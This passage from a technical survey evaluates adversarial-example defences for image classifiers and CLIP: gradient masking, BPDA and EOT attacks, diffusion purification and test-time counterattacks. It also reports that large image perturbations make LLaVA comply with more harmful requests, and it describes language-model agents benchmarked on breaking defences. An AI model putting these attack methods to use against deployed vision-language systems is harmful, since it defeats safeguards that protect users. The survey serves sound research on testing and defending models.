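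Larger attack budgets also weaken the defence, by an amount that depends on the method. For models that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 2/255, doubling the attack budget to 4/255 reduced ImageNet accuracy from 62.3% to 37.3% for TeCoA and from 46.1% to 16.6% for FARE. Much larger perturbations, of up to 64/255, can still make LLaVA answer more harmful requests. With FARE, it complied with 23 of 40 requests when the image was perturbed and 13 when it was not. With the original CLIP and a perturbed image, it complied with 36. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that a better attack might do more damage.

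On new tasks, less robustness remains when the classes are similar. On STL-10, whose ten classes include aeroplanes and cats, the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 96.0% on clean images and 74.4% under attack at that budget. On Cars, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 12.7%, and on aircraft models from 22.0% to 2.6%. Nern and colleagues' condition may explain this. When the sentences for two classes lie close together, their scores are usually close too, and a small movement of the features is enough to change the answer.

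## Attack tests of defences that alter the input

Adversarial fine-tuning changes an encoder's weights, whereas a defence that alters the image can be added to any classifier, including one that its user can't retrain. Researchers have reported high robust accuracy for many such defences, but later attacks removed most of it. Often the defence had made the gradient useless to the attacker without making the classifier's answers more stable.

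### Hidden gradients

If a defence makes the gradient of the loss zero, random or wrong, PGD fails to find a perturbation that fools the classifier, even when one lies well within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can cause it. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, a random step gives a different gradient on every run, and a very long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode.

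The study examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose inventors all argued that they resisted white-box attack. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits their inventors had set. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claimed accuracy.

Several results in a defence's own tests can reveal the problem:

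- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or an unlimited one leaves some accuracy.

Each of these means that the white-box attack is missing perturbations that exist. Their absence doesn't prove that the gradients are sound.

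### Two remedies

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps such as rounding. Let $g$ be a filter and $f$ the classifier behind it. The attack runs the image through both as usual, but when computing the gradient it replaces $g$ with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Most filters return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest substitute leaves the image unchanged:

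$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 108, 109 and 110 all become 96, so the gradient at 109 is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at 96 instead. If that gradient is positive, the attack raises the original value in steps of 2, from 109 to 111 and then to 113, which the filter rounds to 128. Here the filter has enlarged a change of 4 in the pixel to a change of 32 in the classifier's input.

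Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random change $t$, the attack averages the gradient over $k$ runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\;\approx\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)) .$$

If the gradient at one pixel is $+1$ on 60% of runs and $-1$ on the rest, an attack that uses a single run moves this pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. The average of 100 runs has the wrong sign about 2% of the time, so averaging gives a reliable direction but takes 100 times the computation.

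An attacker can easily combine the two methods. The study also describes a third method for defences that run an optimisation loop. This method rewrites the image in terms of other variables so that the attack does not have to pass through the loop.

### Filters and compression

Guo and colleagues proposed five filters for ImageNet classifiers, including cropping, JPEG compression, rounding to fewer brightness levels, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. In their tests, the strongest filters kept accuracy above 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used EOT against cropping, BPDA against rounding and JPEG, and both against the rest. These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest filter, at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

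Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border. The strongest attack its inventors tried left 32.8% accuracy, and they called an attack that accounted for more of the random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0% with perturbations of about 8/255.

A masked gradient can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a series of ones and zeros, which blocks the ordinary gradient. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack using BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The model had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it did not learn to withstand stronger attacks.

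### Removing high frequencies

*DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) presents a correction method for users who have a trained classifier but not its training data. A detector is trained on unrelated images and then adapted to unlabelled test images. It flags suspicious inputs, which the method then corrects in four steps.

1. Split the image into spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail.
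2. Keep only the frequencies within a small radius, and measure how closely the result resembles the flagged image.
3. Classify the result ten times with some of the network's units switched off at random. If it keeps getting the flagged image's suspect answer, the perturbation has probably survived.
4. Widen the radius until the risk of contamination outweighs the resemblance, and classify the image at the last acceptable radius.

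On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DAD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.02 points. But Nayak and colleagues computed every perturbation on the undefended network, so the attack did not take the defence into account. An attacker who knew of DAD could confine the perturbation to low frequencies and add the detector's score to the loss.

They also compare the 37.37% with figures of 38.5% to 54.4% for models with various forms of robust training. The attacks on those models were aimed at the models' own weights, while the attacks on DAD were aimed at a different system, so the comparison favours DAD.

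### Dithering

*Dithering Defense* uses a printing technique, Floyd–Steinberg dithering, to defend frozen encoders. The algorithm visits the pixels in order, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, and passes the rounding error to neighbours it has not yet visited. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a flat patch with a value of 64 becomes a roughly equal mixture of 0 and 127.5. A blur can then smooth out the speckle.

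The tests used the smallest DINOv2 with PascalVOC photographs and a perturbation budget of 3/255. The strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over copies of the image in which blocks have been randomly altered, to make the perturbation survive processing. The first three columns give accuracy on clean images and under attacks designed without regard to the defence. The last column gives the worst result from an adaptive version of SIA. All figures are percentages.

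| Input processing | Clean | PGD | SIA | Adaptive SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |
| JPEG | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 | – |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion denoising, high noise | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | – |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Dithering, three levels, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |

A test that doesn't account for a defence can reveal little about the defence's robustness. JPEG compression, for example, appears to protect half the images from PGD but fails against SIA, even though SIA doesn't target JPEG specifically.

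The adaptive attack on dithering looks weak too. It rounds the image during the attack, either at every step or at a random half of the steps, and computes gradients as if the rounding changed nothing. One version that rounds at every step left even the undefended model with 91.6% accuracy, so it barely works as an attack. The results for blur add to the doubt. Blurring has an exact gradient, so an attacker can differentiate through it. Yet the adaptive attack lowered the accuracy of the model defended by blur alone by only 2.4 points, which suggests that the attack did not account for the blur.

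A better attack might succeed by changing broad areas of the image together. Dithering and blur both roughly preserve the average brightness of a patch, so a perturbation that slightly brightens some patches and darkens others should pass through both. The 77.3% is an upper bound that such an attack could lower, perhaps by a lot.

The same caution applies to the results for larger encoders. On image retrieval, the large DINOv2 with dithering but no blur scored 88.9 out of 100 under a defence-unaware SIA attack, the same as the undefended model's score on clean images.

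### Defences that optimise each image

Some defences run a small optimisation whenever an image arrives. An anti-adversary layer takes the classifier's first answer $\hat y$ and alters the image to make the classifier more confident of it:

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'} L(f(x'),\hat y).$$

The layer is meant to cancel an attack that lowers the classifier's confidence. But raising confidence in an answer doesn't change the answer, so a perturbation that fools the undefended classifier almost always fools the defended one too. Because the layer raises confidence nearly everywhere, it flattens the loss and leaves PGD with little gradient to follow, much as in the overconfident model that Croce and Hein examined.

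The hedge defence pushes the image away from every class at once. It is based on the idea that a wrong answer is less stable than a right one, so the push should change a wrong answer before it changes a right one.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked both of these defences and seven similar ones. Their attacker knew all the weights but not the random numbers drawn during a run. They also tested each defence's static model, which is the same classifier without the added optimisation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at 8/255 unless stated otherwise. Time is relative to the static model.

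| Defence | Time | First test | Re-test | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Stable differential-equation layer (SODEF) | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Reversal with a contrastive loss | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| One-step learned purification | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
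| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Closed-loop control (2/255) | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Denoising with a score network (ADP) | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

For closed-loop control, the first figure is Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, which had given about 50%.

Four of the nine defences made an already robust classifier less robust, and a fifth, the anti-adversary layer, made no difference. The other four started from classifiers with little or no robustness and ended up less robust than classifiers trained with ordinary adversarial training. Only ADP improved sizeably on its own static model, and it took 176 times as long to run. Croce and colleagues concluded that none of the nine significantly improved on static defences.

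RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class, succeeded against the anti-adversary layer because it was unaffected by the layer's inflated confidence. Perturbations computed on the static model reduced accuracy slightly more, to 63.7%. The successful attack on self-supervised purification averaged the gradients at each intermediate image in the loop, which pushed the whole process towards a wrong answer.

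Two of the original tests were flawed because the inventors ran AutoAttack on the static model and passed the results to the defended one. When AutoAttack can't fool a model, its standard code returns the original image. The static models were already fairly robust, so most of the images passed on were clean. With SODEF, this method gave 60.9% accuracy, while passing on the unsuccessful perturbations as well gave 52.2%.

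Croce and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for testing such defences.

1. Compute perturbations on the static model and try them on the defended one, including those that failed against the static model.
2. Use black-box attacks to check that the defence improves on the static model.
3. Run a strong white-box attack through the whole defence.
4. If its gradients fail, use BPDA with several different approximations.
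5. Average over any randomness, or fix the random seed at each step of the attack.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and be suspicious if it does worse than a defence-unaware one.

### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which cleans images before classification using a diffusion model, a model trained to remove noise. DiffPure needs no change to the classifier and no examples of attacks.

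1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ between 0 and 1, usually a low one.
2. Shrink the pixel values of the incoming image $x_a$ slightly and add random noise $\epsilon$: $$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon ,$$ where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises.
3. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise and remove a little of it. Repeat this many times, adding a small amount of fresh noise at each step, until the image is clean.
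4. Give the result to the classifier.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use $t^* = 0.1$. With a common noise schedule, $\alpha$ is about 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change to any pixel value. The broad shapes in the image survive because they extend over many pixels.

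Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images in KL divergence. The theorem doesn't show that the gap closes before the noise destroys the image's content, or that the classifier will answer correctly. The same noising and denoising can provide a certificate of robustness, by a separate argument, if the defender classifies many noisy copies of the image.

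In tests on 512 images, DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 89.0% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the comparison reached 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.9% robust accuracy, compared with 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

When they removed the randomness from the denoising, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy barely changed. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. It could also mean that the randomness was weakening the attack, in which case the 70.6% figure overstates the defence's robustness.

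### Better gradients through the purifier

Attacking DiffPure takes a lot of memory because computing a gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate.

BPDA needs little memory, but its simplest form assumes that the purifier returns nearly the same image it receives. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers and found that this roughly holds for blur and JPEG. Diffusion purifiers make much larger structured changes, even to clean images, so the substitute gradient is a poor match for the true one. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists unstable gradients, high memory use and randomness as the three obstacles to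 attacking diffusion purifiers.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) solved the memory problem by attacking a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They then tested the resulting perturbations on the full purifier. The attack used 200 steps of PGD, with each gradient averaged over 20 runs.

Later studies used the gradient of the whole purifier. *ADBM* (2024), which introduced its own purifier, re-tested DiffPure this way for comparison. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used gradient checkpointing in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their attack stores only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards and recalculates the rest one step at a time. The gradient is exact, and memory no longer grows with the number of steps.

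The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Test | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | PGD with averaging | 74.4 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.6 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | PGD with averaging | 46.8 |
| *ADBM* | Whole purifier | White-box adaptive attack | 45.8 |
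| Du and colleagues | Whole purifier | PGD with averaging | 45.7 |

The better gradient accounted for most of the difference, but only with a suitable attack. Accuracy was nearly 17 percentage points higher under AutoAttack, the usual minimum test for a static model, than under PGD with averaging.

Du and colleagues also let the defender purify each image 50 times and average the classifier's outputs. Clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, but robust accuracy fell slightly, to 42.8%. A version of the defence with a discrete diffusion model had a robust accuracy of only 35.3%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients with averaging and found that DiffPure and a related purifier, GDMP, were weaker than first claimed.

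GDMP steers the denoising so that the output stays close to the input image. Its accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA but 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack. Without the steering, accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack rose to 38.4%. This makes sense because a purifier that stays close to an attacked image will preserve more of the perturbation.

Adding a second defence can make a system easier to attack. Lee and Kim also put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, a combination that Nie and colleagues had found improved robustness. With the stronger attack, the purifier lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 noise steps and to 53.0% with 200.

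DiffPure still kept more accuracy in these tests than most of the input filters did in theirs. On CIFAR-10, however, its 43–47% is well below the 66% that Lee and Kim measured for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, they measured 38.7% for DiffPure and 39.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with clean accuracy of 71.5% and 63.9% respectively. DiffPure looks competitive there, but the attack ran for only 20 steps instead of 200. Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained DINOv3 models have since exceeded 55% at the same perturbation budget.

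Randomness in the denoising also appears to help less when attacks use better gradients. In Nie and colleagues' tests, removing it lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 31 points. *ADBM* used the gradient of the whole purifier and measured a drop of only 4.6 points, from 45.8% with random denoising to 41.2% with a deterministic version. Both versions still added random noise before denoising, so this comparison doesn't show how much protection that noise gives.

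### What a failed attack shows

An attack can fail because no working perturbation exists within the budget, or because the attack didn't find one that does. The more often the same attack would also fail against a weak defence, the weaker its failure is as evidence that a defence is robust.

Suppose, for illustration, that one new defence in ten is sound. If an attack always fails against sound defences and fails half the time against weak ones, a defence that survives it has a probability of being sound of

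$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.5}\approx 18\%.$$

If the attack fails against only one weak defence in twenty, the probability is about 69%. The inventor's own attack is usually closer to the first case. Seven of the nine defences from 2018 relied on masked gradients, and all nine that Croce and colleagues examined lost accuracy when re-tested.

Some failed attacks are easy to recognise. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier used a U-Net, a common image-to-image network, to approximate the purifier's gradient. Accuracy under the attack at 8/255 was 69%, higher than with no attack, so the attack had plainly found no useful direction.

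Other failures appear only when the attack runs for longer. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested diffusion purifiers that clean web pages before an AI agent reads them as images. Its adaptive attack computed gradients through every denoising step and averaged them over the noise. On 20 shopping pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for the other. With a perturbation budget of 128/255, which is large enough to turn any page uniform grey, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Unless guessing alone can reach those figures, the attack still failed to find perturbations that work.

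Thorough attacks can also be slow. One attack in the *Keep It Real* experiments took two days on two A100 chips, even though it covered only 64 images and the purifier was cut to nine diffusion steps. A defence that takes more computation to attack is harder to test, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that this doesn't make it robust. Two defences that fall to the same perturbations are equally robust, even if one takes a second to attack and the other takes ten.

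### Automating the attacker

An independent attacker is more likely than the inventor to find a defence's weakness, but expert time is scarce. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could carry out these attacks instead. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and must produce perturbed images that fool the defended classifier. A program can easily score the agent by running the classifier on those images.

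The benchmark started from more than 600,000 papers, which were filtered down to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after several hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

| Version and attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
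| Preprint, best agent on real defences | 54% | 21% |
| Conference version, best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises use ideas from published defences but have short, clean code. The gap between the columns therefore suggests that untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Some real defences already had published attacks, which the models could have seen in training. But in the preprint's tests, giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't improve its results much.

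Breaking an implementation doesn't always discredit the original defence, since Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions or suboptimal settings. The scores also come from 2024 and 2025 models. Agents have since become far more capable at long programming tasks, so 37% is probably a poor guide to how many of the real defences they could break now.

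## Attack tests of test-time defences for CLIP

Test-time defences for CLIP need no retraining, and their published robustness scores are often far higher than those for adversarial fine-tuning. Almost all of these scores come from tests using perturbations computed on undefended CLIP. Attacks aimed at the defences themselves have removed most of the robustness.

### Test-time counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed countering the attacker's perturbation with a second one. Their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), starts from an observation about noise. If $g$ is the encoder and $n$ is random noise, the drift

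$$\tau(x)=\frac{\|g(x+n)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2}$$

measures how far the noise moves the features, relative to their length. Under weak noise, images altered by PGD drifted less than clean images did. Xing and colleagues call this false stability, and suggest that the attack has trapped the image in a small region of feature space.

They explain it with a linear approximation. PGD follows the directions in which the features respond most strongly, while random noise points mostly in other directions and so has little further effect. This isn't a proof, because moving along a sensitive direction doesn't necessarily make the endpoint less sensitive, but they observed the effect on all 16 of their datasets.

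TTC handles each image as follows.

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to every pixel value and measure the drift.
2. If the drift is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and run a few steps of PGD to push the features as far as possible from where they were: $$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 .$$
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, add the average to the image, and classify the result. Later steps count for more. With two steps, the last perturbation gets about 87% of the weight.

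The counterattack uses no label or text, so it moves the features away from the suspect position without knowing where they should go.

The tests used CLIP ViT-B/32. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average robust accuracy on the 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered average clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, it raised average robust accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6% but lowered average clean accuracy to 56.0%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

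Raising the drift threshold increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. At an attack budget of 1/255, raising the threshold to 0.4 gave 44.5% robust and 47.8% clean accuracy, while lowering it to 0.05 gave 4.6% robust and 61.6% clean accuracy. The best number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which a defender can't know in advance, so Xing and colleagues recommend at most three.

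TTC also works on top of a fine-tuned encoder. At 1/255 it raised FARE's average from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to TeCoA's features responding much less to small pixel changes, which limits how far the counterattack can shift them.

*TAPT* (2024), which tunes text and image prompts for each test image, appeared a few months before TTC, although the TTC paper describes its method as the first test-time defence for CLIP. *TAPT* starts from prompts already tuned on ImageNet, however, whereas TTC needs no training.

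### Other ways to correct an attacked image

**Prompt tuning.** R-TPT (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes 64 randomly altered copies of the image and keeps those that CLIP classifies confidently. It measures confidence by the entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, which is low when one class dominates. It then adjusts the text prompt with one gradient step to lower the entropy for each copy. Finally, it averages the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies whose features are close to those of other copies.

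Nearly all of the method's benefit comes from the averaging. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested the method's parts separately on eight datasets, using a large CLIP model and a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 55.1% with a plain average over the copies, 61.6% with a weighted average, and 61.9% with the full method, including prompt tuning.

**Purification of features.** CLIPure cleans the feature vector instead of the image. According to *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), it models how likely a feature vector is, using either a diffusion model or cosine similarity, and uses this to remove the attacker's change. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the vector has 512 numbers and the image has 150,528, so each cleaning step takes little computation once the encoder has run.

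**Correction from augmentation drift.** Su and Balogh's own method, ATAC, makes five copies of the image: one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. The shift from the original's features to each copy's features is a drift vector. For a clean image the drift vectors point in different directions, but for an attacked image they tend to agree. If their average cosine similarity to the mean drift exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the features $g(x)$ with

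$$g(x)+7\Big(\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}g(x_i)-g(x)\Big),$$

rescaled to unit length. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, evidently by mistake, since that would move the features away from the copies.)

**Frequency-based correction.** In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacked image's features become severely inconsistent as a filter progressively weakens some of the image's spatial frequencies. Their defence uses this inconsistency to correct the image.

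**Energy-guided adjustment.** ET3 alters the image to lower its energy, a number computed from the model's scores. For a classifier with class scores $s_k$, energy is usually defined as $-\ln\sum_k e^{s_k}$, which is low when at least one class fits the image well. The ET3 paper compares the method with earlier defences on an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, so its results on the original CLIP may not show it at its best.

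### Traces of the correct answer in the perturbation

Su and Balogh tested ATAC on 13 datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255. It scored 80.9% on attacked images but only 60.2% on clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it scored 16.5% on clean photographs and 65.6% on attacked ones. Attacking a photograph can't make the country easier to recognise, so the extra accuracy must come from information in the perturbation.

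An attack that raises the loss for the correct class moves the image's features away from that class. Rotating the image undoes part of this movement, which shows the direction back. Suppose the attack moves the features by 10 units and the rotations undo 2 of them on average. ATAC multiplies this 2-unit shift by seven and moves the features back by 14 units, so they end up 4 units beyond their starting point, closer to the correct class than before the attack.

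Su and Balogh checked this explanation by varying how much the attack depended on the correct label. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six datasets. None of these attacks took ATAC into account.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops once CLIP is wrong | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Pushing the features away without a label | 10.0 | 37.5 |
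| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer would use the last attack anyway, and it would more than halve ATAC's accuracy even if the attacker didn't know about ATAC. The result at 127.5/255 also shows that these attacks are far from the worst case, because that budget is enough to turn every image the same grey, and no defence could then do better than chance.

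Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, call the effect label leakage. They measured it in AOM and Defend-CLIP, two defences that average the features of noisy copies of an image and then move the original features past that average. Researchers usually attack every test image, including those that CLIP already gets wrong. At strong settings, the correction fixed about two-thirds of these wrong answers when the images were attacked, but almost none without the attack. Reported robust accuracy reached 85.3%, although CLIP scored 66.5% on clean images.

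At the settings that Defend-CLIP's developers chose, the inflation is smaller, between 0.5 and 4.5 percentage points depending on the budget. Malik, Aremu and colleagues avoid it by attacking only images that CLIP classifies correctly. This removes the impossible scores but not their cause, because perturbations of the remaining images still point away from the correct class and a correction can still exploit that.

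### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods change how the defence decides whether to act. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adds a border around the image and compares the image's features before and after. If their cosine similarity is above 0.8, it passes the image straight to CLIP. Otherwise, it adjusts the border with one gradient step to make the predictions more confident, then combines the predictions for several altered copies. On ViT-B/32 under 100-step PGD, with the same perturbation limit of 4/255, TTP averaged 39.7% on eight datasets, compared with 35.3% for R-TPT and 34.3% for a plain average over altered copies.

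Malik, Naseer and Khan found that false stability reverses under strong noise. An attacked image's features then move further than a clean image's, which makes the two easier to tell apart. Their drift gate adds noise of up to 24/255 and runs another defence only if the features move by more than 0.85. When the gate replaced TTC's own threshold, clean accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.2% and robust accuracy stayed at about 70%. The gate doesn't work with FARE, because adversarial fine-tuning removes most of the difference in drift between clean and attacked images.

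Adding random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no other defence, raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%. Evidently, even a very simple change to the image can undo a perturbation computed on undefended CLIP.

Other variants change the correction. DOC sends TTC's counterattack in more varied directions, and MAC, which Kim and Um (2026) describe in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, guides the counterattack with several altered views of the image. SS-TPT builds on R-TPT and tunes the prompt using measures of how stable and suitable the views are. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* relies on attacks being fragile to changes of view and not guided by the meaning of the image.

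ReACT-CLIP adjusts the strength of the correction to each image. It adds weak and strong noise and compares how far each moves the features, $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$:

$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma=0.03+0.042\,r .$$

If the weak noise moves the features by 0.2 and the strong noise by 0.5, then $r=1.5$ and $\sigma=0.093$. The method makes ten copies with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, averages their features, and moves the original features twice the distance to that average. It makes this correction only if the sum of $r$ and a measure of how much slight edits change the class probabilities is at least 0.7. Malik, Aremu and colleagues fitted the formula for $\sigma$ to PGD attacks on Caltech256, which is also one of their 12 test datasets.

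The table gives their results for ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD, averaged over those datasets, in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| DOC | 62.9 | 43.7 | 32.4 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
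| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

ReACT-CLIP does slightly better at 16/255 than at 1/255. Malik, Aremu and colleagues explain that weak perturbations are harder to tell from clean images, so the defence misses more of them. But true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the last column measures resistance to one way of attacking within that budget.

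### TTC's scores in different papers

TTC's robust accuracy at 4/255 ranges from 7% to 70%, depending on who tested it. All figures in the last two columns are percentages.

| Test | CLIP model | Datasets | PGD steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 10 | 56.0 | 20.6 |
| Su and Balogh | ViT-B/32 | 13 | 10 | 58.7 | 19.7 |
| Li, Pang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 8 | 100 | 56.7 | 6.8 |
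| Malik, Aremu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 9 | 100 | 60.1 | 31.3 |
| Malik, Naseer and Khan | ViT-L/14 | 8 | 100 | 61.7 | 69.7 |

The choice of datasets accounts for only a little of the fall to 6.8%. Seven of the eight datasets in the later test were also in the original, and on those seven TTC averaged 17.0% in the original test and 7.0% in the later one.

The 100 attack steps probably weren't the main cause of the low score either. In Li, Pang and colleagues' test, TTC scored 83.5% on clean pets and 48.1% on clean cars. These scores almost exactly match the original two-step version of TTC (83.4% and 48.2%), rather than the five-step version its developers used at this budget (64.7% and 41.5%), so the low score seems to come largely from a weaker setting of the defence. Malik, Aremu and colleagues' clean scores match the five-step version, which kept 31.3% under 100 steps of PGD in their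 test. It averaged 21.7% on the same nine datasets under ten steps in the original test, so a longer attack on undefended CLIP isn't necessarily harder for TTC to undo.

The 69.7% comes from a much larger encoder trained on a different set of images. Malik, Naseer and Khan also measured false stability with noise of 2/255 instead of 4/255. When they removed the threshold and ran the counterattack on every image, accuracy was 70.9% on attacked images and 21.3% on clean ones. Because the counterattack greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, the defence is usable only if it can identify which images to leave alone.

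Tests with stronger attacks don't settle how robust TTC is. Nie, Zhang and colleagues write that existing test-time defences aren't robust enough against such attacks, but their summary doesn't single out TTC. Malik, Aremu and colleagues measured TTC's accuracy under AutoAttack at 23.6% for 4/255 and 6.1% for 16/255. However, if AutoAttack runs only on undefended CLIP, it uses no more information about TTC than PGD does.

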